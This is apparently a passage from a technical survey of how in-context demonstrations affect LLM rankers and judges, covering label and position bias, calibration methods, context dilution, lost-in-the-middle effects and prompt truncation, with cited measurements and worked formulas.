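Label bias still affects models that judge other models' answers. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) gave such a judge four examples, of which one, two or three had the verdict "Yes". It concluded that the bias is directional, not symmetric, so a surplus of "Yes" need not shift the verdicts as much as an equal surplus of "No".

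### The order of the examples and their place in the prompt

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tried all 24 orders of four film reviews on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of many sizes. Some orders gave accuracy above 85% and others about 50%. No order was good for every model. One order reached 88.7% with the largest GPT-2 but only 51.6% with the next smaller one, and the correlation across orders between the scores of the 2.7-billion and 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 models was just 0.05. Most of the failing prompts produced very unbalanced predictions, which suggests that label bias was the cause.

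Newer models are less sensitive to the order of examples. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 14 open models with up to 27 billion parameters, along with GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model. They tried ten sets of examples in ten orders each, with 8 to 28 examples per prompt. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.020 when they reordered a set and 0.023 when they replaced it. For GPT-5 nano, order mattered slightly more than the choice of examples (0.023 against 0.020). These effects are far smaller than the 39-point swing in GPT-3, though the prompts also contained more examples. Good orders did not transfer between tasks. The best order for one set of mathematics problems did no better than an average order on another.

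The position of the whole block of examples can also affect accuracy. In *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, Cobbina and Zhou (2025) put the same five examples at the start or end of the system message, or before or after the question in the user's message. They tested ten open models on eight tasks, none of which was ranking. Accuracy was usually highest with the examples at the start of the system message. In question answering, putting the examples after the question changed over 30% of the answers without improving accuracy.

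Larger models' predictions generally changed less when the examples were moved. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, moving the examples from the user's message to the start of the system message changed over 20% of predictions for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 and under 10% for the 70-billion version. There were exceptions, such as Llama 3 70B, which did much better on school mathematics with the examples at the end. The few-shot ranking prompts described earlier place the examples before the item to judge, which appears safer on this evidence.

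### Copying an example's answer

A model may also copy the answer from the example that most resembles the new item. In ordinary tests, copying and understanding often give the same answer, so Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a task in *From Copying to Composition* where the answers differ. Each prompt defines endings for made-up words. For instance, "big" adds "-or", "one" adds "-um" and "many" adds "-nak", and an example shows that "big one zud" becomes "zud-or-um". The model must then form "big many wug", a combination that no example shows. Following the rule gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the nearest example's ending gives "wug-or-um".

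Of 17 models, six strongly preferred the copied answer, eight strongly preferred the correct one, and three had no strong preference. Size did not explain the difference. Pythia, an older research model with 12 billion parameters, copied the answer, while Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters applied the rule.

Copying can also mislead people who build tests. Wong, Tennyson and colleagues (2026) noticed in preliminary trials for *CME-SpectrumBench*, a benchmark of physics data analysis, that models sometimes repeated an example's answer without analysing the new data. They then made sure that no test answer matched an example's answer, so copying could not raise a score.

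In extreme cases, examples lead a model to give nearly the same answer to everything. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could tell if one sentence follows from another, using tricky pairs that share the same words. Without examples, Llama 2 70B was right on 66.9% of the pairs where the second sentence did follow and 40.7% of those where it did not. With three random examples, these figures became 100.0% and 3.6%. The test had equal numbers of both kinds, so the gain and loss nearly cancelled out, and overall accuracy fell only from 53.8% to 51.8%. GPT-4's results on the same pairs barely changed.

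### Calibration with an empty input

Zhao and colleagues' remedy measures the bias by giving the model nothing to judge. The program keeps the instruction and examples, but replaces the new item with a content-free text such as "N/A". Any preference that remains must come from the prompt or the model's training. The program then divides each label's probability by its probability on the content-free input and renormalises:

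$$\hat p_y=\frac{p_y/p_y^{\text{cf}}}{\sum_{y'}p_{y'}/p_{y'}^{\text{cf}}}$$

Here $p_y$ is the probability of label $y$ for the real item, and $p_y^{\text{cf}}$ is its probability for the content-free one. In one of their prompts, the model scored "N/A" as 61.8% positive. A review scored as 60% positive would then get 0.600/0.618 = 0.97 for positive and 0.400/0.382 = 1.05 for negative. After renormalising, it is only 48% positive, so its label changes to negative. Across tasks, this contextual calibration raised the accuracy of GPT-2 and GPT-3 by up to 30 percentage points.

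Content-free calibration does not remove every effect of the examples. When Lu and colleagues applied it to GPT-2, accuracy rose a lot but still varied widely with the order. "N/A" is also an odd input, so the bias on it may differ from the bias on real texts. *Beyond Performance* (2024) estimates the bias from the demonstrations instead. The method holds out each demonstration in turn, has the model label it with the others as examples, and averages the resulting probabilities. With 8 or 16 demonstrations, this worked much better than content-free calibration, but considerable bias remained on some tasks.

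### When label bias changes a pointwise ranking

Label bias lowers classification accuracy because a classifier compares each probability with a fixed threshold. For one film-review prompt, Zhao and colleagues found that raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.68 would have given 94% accuracy. The threshold was wrong, but the model had already put the reviews in nearly the right order, and ranking needs no threshold. The consequences for ranking described below are derived from the scoring formulas, not reported in the classification studies. The worked examples use invented numbers, and measurements from actual rankers are included where they exist.

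With Yes-or-No scoring, a bias that adds the same amount to every passage's logit gap $\Delta(q,d)$ leaves the ranking unchanged, whether it comes from the answer words or from the demonstrations. Contextual calibration subtracts one number, the gap for the content-free input, from every passage's gap, so it cannot improve nDCG@10 in this setting.

The same holds for any correction that keeps scores in the same order. Zhuang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Ranking*, fitted such a correction to human relevance judgements and note that it "never changes a ranking". They wanted probabilities reliable enough for a program to choose how many passages to return for each query. Jev, a commercial model from September 2026 that returns a probability for each relevance level, was overconfident. Assessors judged only 66% of the passages it scored above 0.9 to be relevant. Using the corrected probabilities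 to choose the number of passages gave an F1 score, which balances missed passages against irrelevant ones, of 0.638, compared with 0.506 for always returning ten.

This argument can fail when scores are rounded. Jev reports probabilities to two decimal places, so gaps of 4, 5 and 6 would appear as 0.98, 0.99 and 1.00. If the examples added 2 to every gap, all three passages would score 1.00 and the program could no longer order them. Such ties do affect results. When Zhuang and colleagues gave Jev three relevance labels instead of two, its mean nDCG@10 fell by 0.008 if ties were broken by BM25's order, but rose by 0.011 if they were broken at random.

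Label bias does more harm when it differs between passages. Write $b_d$ for the bias on passage $d$. A better passage $d$ falls below a worse one $d'$ when

$$b_{d'}-b_d>\Delta(q,d)-\Delta(q,d')$$

Suppose the better of two passages has a gap of 1.5 and the other has a gap of 1.0. If the better passage's prompt ends with a "No" example that lowers its gap by 0.4, and the other's ends with a "Yes" example that raises its gap by 0.4, the gaps become 1.1 and 1.4, and the order reverses. This can happen when examples are drawn separately for each passage. Liu and colleagues got nearly identical scores from separate and shared examples, which suggests that the risk is small for Flan-T5-XL, though a model that copies more might do worse.

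Using the same examples for every passage removes this source of variation, but others remain. If a model copies the answer of the most similar example, a passage that resembles a "Yes" example gets a larger boost than one that resembles a "No" example. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) studies how models can also learn from their examples to associate a label with text length. In a reranker, this association would favour long or short passages.

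Correcting these biases requires estimating them separately for each document. *Attention in Large Language Models Yields Efficient Zero-Shot Re-Rankers* (2024) does this for a method that scores documents by how much attention the model gives them. It replaces the query with "N/A", scores every document again, and subtracts this score from the document's score for the real query. This adds only about 30% to the computation.

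*Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (2025) tested that correction on over 4,000 cases in which the relevant document was at most a fifth as long as the longest irrelevant one. With Llama-3.1-8B, the correction raised the share of cases in which the relevant document outscored the long one from 31% to 59%, and nDCG@10 from 0.108 to 0.250. These cases were chosen to be extreme, and the bias comes from the documents rather than from examples, but the results show that calibration can improve a ranking when the correction differs between documents.

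Much of the evidence on relevance judging does not distinguish between the two kinds of bias. *Hybrid Pooling with LLMs via Relevance Context Learning* (2026) had a model label documents ten times per query, each time with a different random example, and the F1 score of the labels varied substantially for many queries. A uniform shift towards "Yes" alone can change F1, so these results don't show how much the order of the documents changed.

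### Graded labels can reverse the order

With three or more labels, even a bias that is equal for every passage can change the ranking. Suppose a model grades passages 0, 1 or 2 and the program ranks them by expected grade. Passage X has probabilities of 0.10, 0.80 and 0.10 for the three grades, and passage Y has 0.55, 0 and 0.45. X scores 1.0 and Y scores 0.9. Now suppose the examples favour grade 2 and double its weight for both passages:

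| Passage | Grade 0 | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Expected grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, before | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Y, before | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| X, after | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.18 | 1.09 |
| Y, after | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 1.24 |

Y overtakes X because more of its probability was on the favoured grade. If the ratio of Y's probability to X's rose with every grade, Y would have the higher expected grade under any weighting of the grades, and no reversal could occur. Here the ratio falls from 5.5 at grade 0 to 0 at grade 1, then rises to 4.5 at grade 2, so the weighting decides which passage ranks higher. With only two labels, the ratio always moves in one direction, so the weighting cannot change the order.

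Calibration can therefore improve or damage a graded ranking. Nobody appears to have measured how often bias from examples causes these reversals, but indirect evidence suggests that they have little effect on average scores. When Zhuang and colleagues ranked passages by the likelihood of the highest grade alone, the mean nDCG@10 of FLAN-UL2 changed by less than 0.01.

The bias does much more damage when documents are ranked by the grade the model writes. On the Covid-19 set, FLAN-UL2 wrote the lowest grade for 4,793 of 5,000 query-document pairs, so nearly all documents tied. With ties in random order, its mean nDCG@10 over eight collections was between 0.20 and 0.36, depending on the set of labels. Expected grades, computed from the probabilities of the same labels, gave 0.47 to 0.48.

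Averages can also hide changes at the top of a ranking. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) varied the order of the possible scores in the prompt. The judge with the least overall bias, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, still changed its choice of best response in 21% to 38% of cases. The paper explains that these changes depend on how much the bias varies between items rather than on its average.

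### Position bias in pairwise ranking

In a pairwise prompt, the answers "A" and "B" stand for the two positions, so a bias towards a label is also a position bias. Let $m$ be the logit margin by which the model prefers passage X to passage Y on their merits, and let $b$ be its bias towards whichever passage comes first. The logit of the first label then exceeds that of the second by

$$m+b\ \text{ when X comes first},\qquad -m+b\ \text{ when Y comes first}$$

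Statisticians have long modelled the effect of display order in paired comparisons with a separate term, and *DIAL* (2026) applies the idea to language models that act as judges.

With a true margin of 0.4 in favor of X and a bias of 0.7 toward the first passage, the first passage leads by 1.1 when X comes first and by 0.3 when X comes second. The model therefore picks the first passage both times, and under Qin and colleagues' rule X gets half a point instead of a win. The logits still contain the preference for X, because X's margins of 1.1 and −0.3 average to the true margin of 0.4. Averaging the two orders cancels any bias that is the same in both.

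Without averaging, every pair with a true margin smaller than the bias becomes a tie. If the margins come from consistent underlying scores and the program compares all pairs, these ties can't give a worse passage a higher total than a better one. They can only leave some passages with equal totals, which are then ranked in BM25's order. In bubble sort, a tie leaves both passages where they are, so a strong position bias pulls the result back towards the initial order. Prompting the model only once per pair is more harmful, because the worse passage wins whenever it comes first and the bias exceeds the margin.

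This explains why Sinhababu and colleagues randomly flip the passages in their pairwise demonstrations. If the relevant passage always came first, every example would have the answer "1", and the prompt would teach the model to prefer the first position, increasing the bias and the number of tied pairs. Flipping cannot balance a prompt with only one example, so the bias favours the first position in some prompts and the second in others. With three examples, all three still have the same answer a quarter of the time.

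Zeng, Tendolkar and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-RankFusion*, avoid this by showing one example twice, with the passages swapped, so the prompt contains one "A" and one "B". They also measured position bias in nine models that reranked BM25's top 100 passages for the TREC 2019 queries. Since each pair appears in both orders, an unbiased model would give "A" and "B" the same average logit. In the table, skew is the probability of "B" minus that of "A", computed from those average logits, so a positive value means the model prefers the second passage. The other columns give nDCG@10 with bubble sort. Calibration here means combining the probabilities from both orders, which picks the same winner as averaging the margins.

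| Model | Skew, no example | Skew, with example | Neither | Example only | Calibration only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XXL | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.679 | 0.686 | 0.697 | 0.711 |
| Flan-UL2 | −0.24 | −0.09 | 0.726 | 0.701 | 0.725 | 0.737 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.06 | −0.26 | 0.654 | 0.664 | 0.696 | 0.715 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.92 | −0.07 | 0.724 | 0.716 | 0.741 | 0.746 |
| Gemma-7B | −1.00 | −0.36 | 0.564 | 0.610 | 0.602 | 0.631 |
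| Vicuna-13B | −0.41 | −0.03 | 0.613 | 0.681 | 0.645 | 0.704 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | −1.00 | −0.72 | 0.651 | 0.701 | 0.668 | 0.712 |
| GPT-3.5 | −0.33 | 0.33 | 0.647 | 0.688 | 0.690 | 0.721 |
| GPT-4 | 0.09 | −0.81 | 0.720 | 0.733 | 0.746 | 0.748 |

The balanced example reduced the skew in six models, increased it in Llama-3-8B and GPT-4, and reversed its direction in GPT-3.5. Recency bias does not account for these changes. The last example answer in the paper's printed prompt is "B", so recency should have moved every model towards "B", but four of the nine moved towards "A".

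The example probably improves ranking mostly in ways other than reducing position bias. On average over the nine models, it added 0.023 to nDCG@10, calibration added 0.026, and the two together added 0.050. If the example had helped mainly by reducing a constant position bias, it would have added little once calibration had cancelled that bias. Consistent with this, Llama-3-70B lost almost all of its skew with the example but ranked slightly worse, while GPT-4 became much more skewed but ranked slightly better, though differences this small can arise by chance with 43 queries. The Gemma and Vicuna rows need extra caution because the paper gives different baselines for them in another table.

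The measurements support the prediction that bias makes a ranking depend on its initial order. Without the example or calibration, bubble sort with Llama-3-8B scored 0.654 when it started from BM25's order, but averaged 0.537 over 100 other starting orders. With both, the scores were 0.715 and 0.702. The gap shrank for all nine models. Contradictory preferences among three or more passages also make sorting depend on the starting order, so ties are probably not the only cause.

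Correcting for order helps most where the bias is large. In *LCES* (2025), a method that grades essays by comparing pairs, swapping the essays changed 51.4% of Mistral-7B's verdicts on one collection. Correction raised its agreement with human grades there from 0.510 to 0.536, but made almost no difference for GPT-4o on another collection. Models trained to judge can still be biased by order. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested RRM-7B, a model trained for pairwise judging, on an instruction-following benchmark, and its score varied between 29.6 and 75.8 with the order of the responses.

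### Label bias in listwise ranking

In a listwise prompt, each label stands for a different passage, so a preference for the label "1" favours whichever passage BM25 ranked first. Copying the answer from an example could also make the ranking worse, because an order such as "B > A > C" doesn't apply to a new set of passages. *Found in the Middle* (2023) reduces position bias by shuffling the list several times, ranking each version, and choosing the order closest to all the resulting rankings.

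Lv, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Emptiness*, adapted content-free calibration to lists at a much lower cost. They keep the query and the passage numbers but leave the passages empty, then measure how likely the model is to pick each number. An unbiased model would pick each of $n$ numbers with probability $1/n$, so they subtract the excess:

$$S(d_i)=P(d_i\mid\text{full list})-\alpha\left(P(d_i\mid\text{empty list})-\frac1n\right)$$

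The weight $\alpha$ grows when the model is unsure, because position is then most likely to decide the answer. The correction raised the mean nDCG@10 of Qwen3-0.6B from 0.499 to 0.549 on five web-search sets and from 0.297 to 0.356 on five specialised ones. Qwen2.5-7B improved on the specialised sets (0.395 to 0.416) but lost about 0.01 on both TREC 2019 and TREC 2020. These prompts had no demonstrations, and nobody appears to have applied the method to a listwise prompt that includes them.

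Removing a ranker's average position bias may not make its preferences consistent. *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (2026) gave models the same candidates in different orders and compared which candidate in each pair ranked higher. Even when candidates in every position were equally likely, on average, to be ranked high, the order of the list could change which of two candidates the model preferred. A correction that assigns one number to each position cannot fix this, because a position's effect also depends on the surrounding candidates.

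## Context dilution: how long prompts weaken the use of each document

Even an example with perfectly balanced labels makes the prompt longer, and the model may then make worse use of the passages it has to judge, an effect called context dilution. It could happen because attention spreads over more tokens, because models make less use of text in the middle of a prompt, or because text that resembles the real input distracts them from it. Sinhababu and colleagues named weak use of the middle as a likely reason why nDCG@10 stopped improving after one pairwise example.

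### How attention spreads

When a model predicts its next token, each attention head gives every earlier token a score and turns the scores into shares that add up to one. Suppose the real input (the current query and its passages) has $m$ tokens with equal scores. Adding $k$ demonstrations of the same length adds $km$ tokens, whose scores lie lower by a margin $\Delta$. The real input's share of the attention is then

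$$a(k)=\frac{m}{m+km\,e^{-\Delta}}=\frac{1}{1+k\,e^{-\Delta}}$$

The length $m$ cancels, so eight short pointwise demonstrations dilute attention as much as eight long listwise ones. The margin matters much more because it enters through an exponential. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) measured the margin in Llama-3.1-8B for prompts that hid one useful passage among many others. A repeated filler sentence about grass and sky scored 7 to 10 below the useful passage. On-topic passages without the answer scored only 2 to 3 below it. On average, a token from an on-topic passage drew about 340 times as much attention as a filler token.

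The table shows the formula's results for margins in the middle of those two ranges, and for a worst case in which the model attends to the demonstrations as strongly as to the real input.

| Demonstrations | Neutral text (Δ = 8.5) | On-topic text (Δ = 2.5) | Equal scores (Δ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.11 |

A demonstration for an unrelated query probably falls between the first two cases, though nobody appears to have measured the margin for ranking prompts.

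Losing some attention need not cause errors. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) had five open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters recall a four-digit code from one sentence in a longer prompt, and measured the share of attention that sentence received. In 126,473 trials with prompts of up to 2,048 tokens, the logarithm of this share explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how far the added text lowered the log probability of the right code, while the logarithm of prompt length explained 2% to 8%. Qwen2.5-1.5B could still recall the code after losing about half of the attention it gave the sentence in a short prompt, but failed abruptly beyond that. If a ranker behaved the same way, eight on-topic demonstrations would do little harm, since they leave 60% of the attention in the table. But Liu observed attention without changing it, so the link may not be causal.

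### Lost in the middle

In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues asked models questions about a set of documents and varied the position of the document that contained the answer. The models did best when that document came first or last and worst when it was in the middle. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), large models reading natural text usually do better when the relevant information is at the end, nearest the question, than when it is at the start.

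The effect also appears in short prompts. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (2025) gave models of four sizes ten film reviews, nine of them positive. The negative review influenced the answer more in first or last place than in the middle. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) attributes the U shape to training on tasks that require both distant and recent information. It also found weaker position effects in encoder–decoder models, a class that includes Flan-T5. These models process the whole input in both directions before generating output. Training can also reduce the effect. Hunyuan-A13B, an open Tencent model, had trouble retrieving facts 30% to 80% of the way through inputs of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) found that further training on long texts made this much easier.

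The most relevant recent test for few-shot prompting is by Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*. They filled prompts with school mathematics problems and worked solutions, which closely resemble demonstrations, and put the problem to solve either in the middle or at the end. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Each percentage is based on 50 problems, so one problem changes it by two points.

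| Model | End, 8K tokens | Middle, 8K | End, 64K | Middle, 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90 | 4 | 94 | 0 |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 96 | 84 | 96 | 8 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 98 | 90 | 100 | 68 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 92 | 80 | 90 | 56 |
| GLM-5.1 | 98 | 98 | 96 | 98 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (reasoning) | 94 | 94 | 98 | 98 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100 | 98 | 100 | 96 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94 | 98 | 98 | 92 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96 | 98 | 94 | 96 |

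Most of the newer models solved the problem wherever it appeared in the prompt. They did worse when Zhang and colleagues removed the solutions from the filler. With 8,000 tokens of unanswered filler problems, the four newest models scored 98% to 100% when the real problem was at the end and 44% to 78% when it was in the middle. The models may have answered a neighbouring problem instead of the real one. Among the five older models, 76% of the wrong answers matched the answer to a filler problem when the real problem was in the middle, compared with 22% when it was at the end. Repeating the real problem at the end of the 8,000-token prompts brought every model back to within four points of its normal score.

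A few-shot ranking prompt puts the real input last, which is the safe position in these results. Accuracy with the input last never fell below 86%, even after 64,000 tokens of worked examples. But these problems were easy for the models, and small changes in score can make a ranking worse even when they would not turn a right answer into a wrong one.

Listwise and large setwise prompts are more exposed to this problem because their input is long and some passages fall in the middle. Li and colleagues varied the number of passages in a setwise prompt, using three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. Mean nDCG@10 was 0.690 with three passages and 0.689 with 20, then dropped sharply with 50 and 100. Length may not be the only reason, since choosing one winner from more options is also harder in itself. When prompts held all the remaining candidates, reversing their order before every call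 lowered nDCG@10 on all three models, by 0.131 for Llama-3.1-8B.

### Length or competing text

Researchers disagree about whether length alone does harm. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, inserted irrelevant text between the facts of a problem and the question. When they extended exam questions to 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B could still repeat the relevant text word for word in 970 of 1,000 cases, but its accuracy fell by 24.2%. Accuracy also fell when they added only whitespace, including when they put it before the facts so that the facts stayed next to the question.

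Du and colleagues then hid the added tokens from the model's attention but left the other tokens' position numbers unchanged. Llama's accuracy on the exam questions, 62.8% without padding, still fell by 11 points with 3,750 hidden tokens and by 21 points with 30,000. Larger commercial models mostly lost less accuracy. With 30,000 tokens of visible whitespace, GPT-4o lost 1 point on the exam questions and 7 on school mathematics.

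Liu disputes the hidden-token test because hiding tokens creates long gaps between positions that do not occur in training, so the test measures something other than ordinary length. In the code-recall task, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right in 96% to 99% of trials when 32,000 tokens of neutral text were visible, but in only 48% to 54% when the same text was hidden. Whitespace is also an unusual input. On exam questions, 4,096 tokens of it lowered the same model's accuracy from 59.1% to 36.0%, while neutral text lowered it only to 57.5%. Visible, ordinary prose therefore seems to do little harm at the lengths of most few-shot prompts, at least in these tasks.

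Competing text reduces accuracy far more. Liu filled some prompts with sentences in the same format as the one that held the code. In prompts of up to 2,048 tokens, sentences that shared only the format made little difference, and the models were right at least 97% of the time. They were right 25% to 52% of the time when at least one of the added sentences gave a different code for the same item.

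A ranking demonstration for an unrelated query resembles the harmless kind of extra text, because it has the same format as the real input but answers a different question. A demonstration chosen because its query is similar is closer to the harmful kind. If the user asks how long cooked lentils keep, an example passage about storing cooked beans could draw attention away from the passages about lentils. Demonstrations with similar queries have usually helped pairwise ranking more than unrelated ones, so the benefit of similarity must outweigh any distraction.

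Two studies of question answering suggest that the first few passages that are on topic but lack the answer cause most of the loss in accuracy. Gao and colleagues kept prompts at 128,000 tokens and replaced filler with such passages. For Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions, replacing the first 10% of the filler caused 58% of the loss. Once a prompt contained many of these passages, removing some of them helped no more than removing the same amount of random text, until almost none were left.

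Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, found that accuracy fell sharply with prompts of only about 1,500 tokens. Given only the correct passage, Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, answered 52.5% of questions exactly. Adding 19 passages that BM25 ranked highly for the question cut this to 24.5%. Replacing 15 of the 19 with passages that BM25 ranked far lower, at nearly the same total length, raised it only to 30.5%. Qwen2.5-1.5B showed the same pattern, scoring 51.5%, 22.0% and 26.5% in the three conditions. Accuracy may have recovered so little because four strong competitors remained, but small models may also struggle with 20 passages of any kind.

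### How many demonstrations fit

Some apparent dilution may be truncation, where part of the prompt never reaches the model. A pairwise MS MARCO example, with a 6-word query and two passages, has about 118 words, or about 154 tokens at roughly 1.3 tokens per word. The pair being ranked and a 30-token instruction leave about 328 of Flan-T5's 512 tokens, enough for two examples. The table repeats this calculation for the other formats and for Zephyr's 4,096-token limit.

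| Format | Words per example | Tokens per example | Examples that fit in 512 tokens | Examples that fit in 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 62 | 81 | 4 | 49 |
| Pairwise | 118 | 154 | 2 | 25 |
| Setwise, four passages | 230 | 300 | 0 | 12 |
| Listwise, 20 passages | 1,128 | 1,467 | 0 (the real input does not fit) | 1 |

These are upper limits because they ignore field names and labels. Li and colleagues measured about 9,300 tokens for one call that ranked 100 passages, or 93 per passage. At that rate, a listwise example takes nearly 1,900 tokens. The limits also assume average lengths, so a prompt that just fits two average pairs will overflow when the passages are longer.

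Other collections leave even less room. A query and two documents take up about 480 tokens in the Covid-19 set and about 560 in SciFact. An average SciFact pair would not fit in Flan-T5's input, even without a demonstration.

Truncating long prompts can make it look as if adding examples has stopped helping. Based on average lengths, eight of the query-likelihood examples that Drozdov and colleagues used would take about 650 tokens. If their program cut prompts at 512, some of the text never reached Flan-T5-XXL, and going from four examples to eight could hardly have helped. Truncation is worse if it removes the end of the prompt, where the real input is. Removing the middle is also risky because, as *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) points out, a model may need text there even if it has trouble using it.

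Counting tokens before each call is enough to tell truncation from dilution. Truncation causes a sudden drop in ranking quality once prompts exceed the context limit, mostly on queries with long passages, while dilution would cause a gradual decline in prompts well under the limit.

### The over-prompting study

The clearest evidence that more examples can lower quality comes from classification. In *The Few-shot Dilemma*, Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025) had seven models sort software requirements into classes. The PROMISE dataset has 12 classes: functional requirements, which describe what the software does, and 11 non-functional kinds such as security and performance. The PURE dataset has 6,118 labelled sentences and only two classes, functional and non-functional. The researchers also ran PROMISE with just these two classes.

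They compared eight example counts from 0 to 160 and three ways to choose the examples: at random, by similarity of meaning, and by TF-IDF, a word-matching score closely related to BM25. To keep rare classes in the prompt, they drew the pool of examples evenly from all classes. On the two-class PROMISE task, TF-IDF gave the best result for every model except Llama-3.2-3B, which did best with random examples. The next table shows the results as the number of TF-IDF examples grew.

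| Model | PURE, two classes | PROMISE, 12 classes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Peaks at about 5 to 20 examples, then declines slowly | No significant drop |
| GPT-3.5 | Peaks at about 5 to 20, then declines slowly | No significant drop |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Peaks at about 5 to 20, then declines slowly | Steep decline |
| Gemma-3-4B | Peaks at about 5 to 20, then declines slowly | Steep decline |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Declines from the start | Steep decline, worst beyond 80 |
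| Mistral-7B | Keeps improving | Steady overall, but rises and then falls if every class counts equally |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Levels off | Improves markedly from 120 to 160 |

With the right number of examples (10 to 20), the small model Llama-3.1-8B reached an F1 score of 0.95 on the two-class PROMISE task, slightly above the 0.94 of the best model that other researchers had trained for the task.

Tang and colleagues attribute the declines to models' limited ability to use long contexts. They suggest that Mistral-7B benefits from the way it passes information between overlapping stretches of text, and DeepSeek-V3 from extra training on long inputs. They tested none of these explanations, and prompt length explains the results poorly. PURE sentences average about 15 words, so 20 examples contain roughly 300 words and 160 contain 2,400. GPT-4o accepts 128,000 tokens, yet its score began to fall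 after at most a few hundred words of examples.

Tang and colleagues also relabelled PROMISE to match a newer software standard and reduced it to nine classes. Every model then performed best with fewer examples than before. The requirements stayed about the same length, so the best number of examples must depend on something besides length, such as how well the labels match what the model learned in training.

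Other causes could produce the same curves. TF-IDF selection adds the most similar examples first, so each further example tends to be less useful than the last. Extra examples may also strengthen label bias. With more than 20, Llama-3.2-3B either labeled every requirement functional or chose labels at random. The curves also come from a single training-test split of each dataset, so small declines may be noise.

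These results may carry over poorly to ranking. Label bias lowers classification accuracy but can leave a ranking unchanged. Examples in a 12-class task also teach the boundaries between classes, whereas a ranker usually needs only one idea of relevance. The numbers of examples aren't comparable either, because 20 PURE sentences have fewer words than three pairwise ranking examples. In ranking too, though, the best number of examples seems likely to depend on the model, and a very small model may not benefit from examples at all.

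### Whether dilution explains the plateau in ranking

Sinhababu and colleagues' suggestion concerns decoder-only models such as Zephyr, which process a prompt from left to right. The real pair comes last, so any examples the model neglects are in the middle. Neglected examples would not improve the ranking, so quality could plateau. They also would not weaken the model's use of the real pair, which keeps the favourable place at the end. Unlike dilution of the real input, this explanation therefore predicts flat quality rather than a decline.

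Zephyr's mean average precision rose with extra examples, which is evidence against dilution. If longer prompts had made the model less accurate at comparing the current passages, mean average precision should have worsened along with nDCG@10. Dilution could still have cancelled part of a gain at the top of the ranking, where the comparisons are closest.

A plateau can occur without dilution. The first example may show the model what the task looks like, and later ones may add little. Dilution also doesn't fit the timing well, because the first example takes away the most attention (0.08 in the on-topic column of the table above, compared with 0.06 for the third). Since the first example is also the one that usually helps, the harm from lost attention must be small compared with the benefit of a useful example.

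Dilution is more plausible for small models with long demonstrations. The models that lost the most among 20 passages had 3 billion parameters or fewer, and a single listwise example doubles the length of the prompt. For pairwise ranking with a few examples on a model of 7 billion parameters or more, dilution is probably a minor cause.

A direct test would replace some of the examples with padding of equal length. Let $s(k)$ be the mean nDCG@10 with $k$ examples, and let $s(1{+}\text{pad})$ be the score with one example and $k-1$ blocks of neutral text, each as long as an example. Then

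$$s(k)-s(1)=\underbrace{\big[s(1{+}\text{pad})-s(1)\big]}_{\text{effect of length}}+\underbrace{\big[s(k)-s(1{+}\text{pad})\big]}_{\text{effect of content}}$$

Suppose a prompt with one example and a prompt with four examples both score 0.680. If the one-example prompt scores 0.660 when padded to the length of the four-example prompt, the extra length lowers the score by 0.020 and the three extra examples raise it by the same amount, so shorter examples would help. If the padded prompt still scores 0.680, neither the length nor the extra examples affect the score, and shortening the examples would not help.

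The padding should be ordinary prose that the model can see, since whitespace and hidden tokens can themselves harm performance. The one real example should appear in each position in turn, so that its position does not affect the comparison. All prompts must fit the model's context limit, and the test needs several hundred queries, far more than TREC 2019 has. The measured effect of content would still combine what the model learns from the examples with how much they distract it. Repantis and colleagues' method could help separate the two by comparing examples on similar topics with equally long examples on distant ones. Nobody appears to have run either comparison on a ranking task.

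## Overconstraint: when examples narrow what the model does

Padding a prompt with neutral text would separate the effect of the examples' length from that of their content, but it would not explain why the content helps or hurts. A worked example can show a model the answer format, the meaning of the labels and, if it includes reasoning, a method for reaching the answer. Copying the format is nearly always useful. Under the overconstraint hypothesis, a capable model may also copy the label meanings or the method where its own judgement would have been better.

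A toy model shows how this could change a ranking. Let $s_0(q,d)$ be the score a model gives a passage without examples, and $e(q,d)$ the score it would give if it judged only by resemblance to the examples. If the examples pull the model part of the way, with a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the score becomes

$$s(q,d)=(1-\lambda)\,s_0(q,d)+\lambda\,e(q,d)$$

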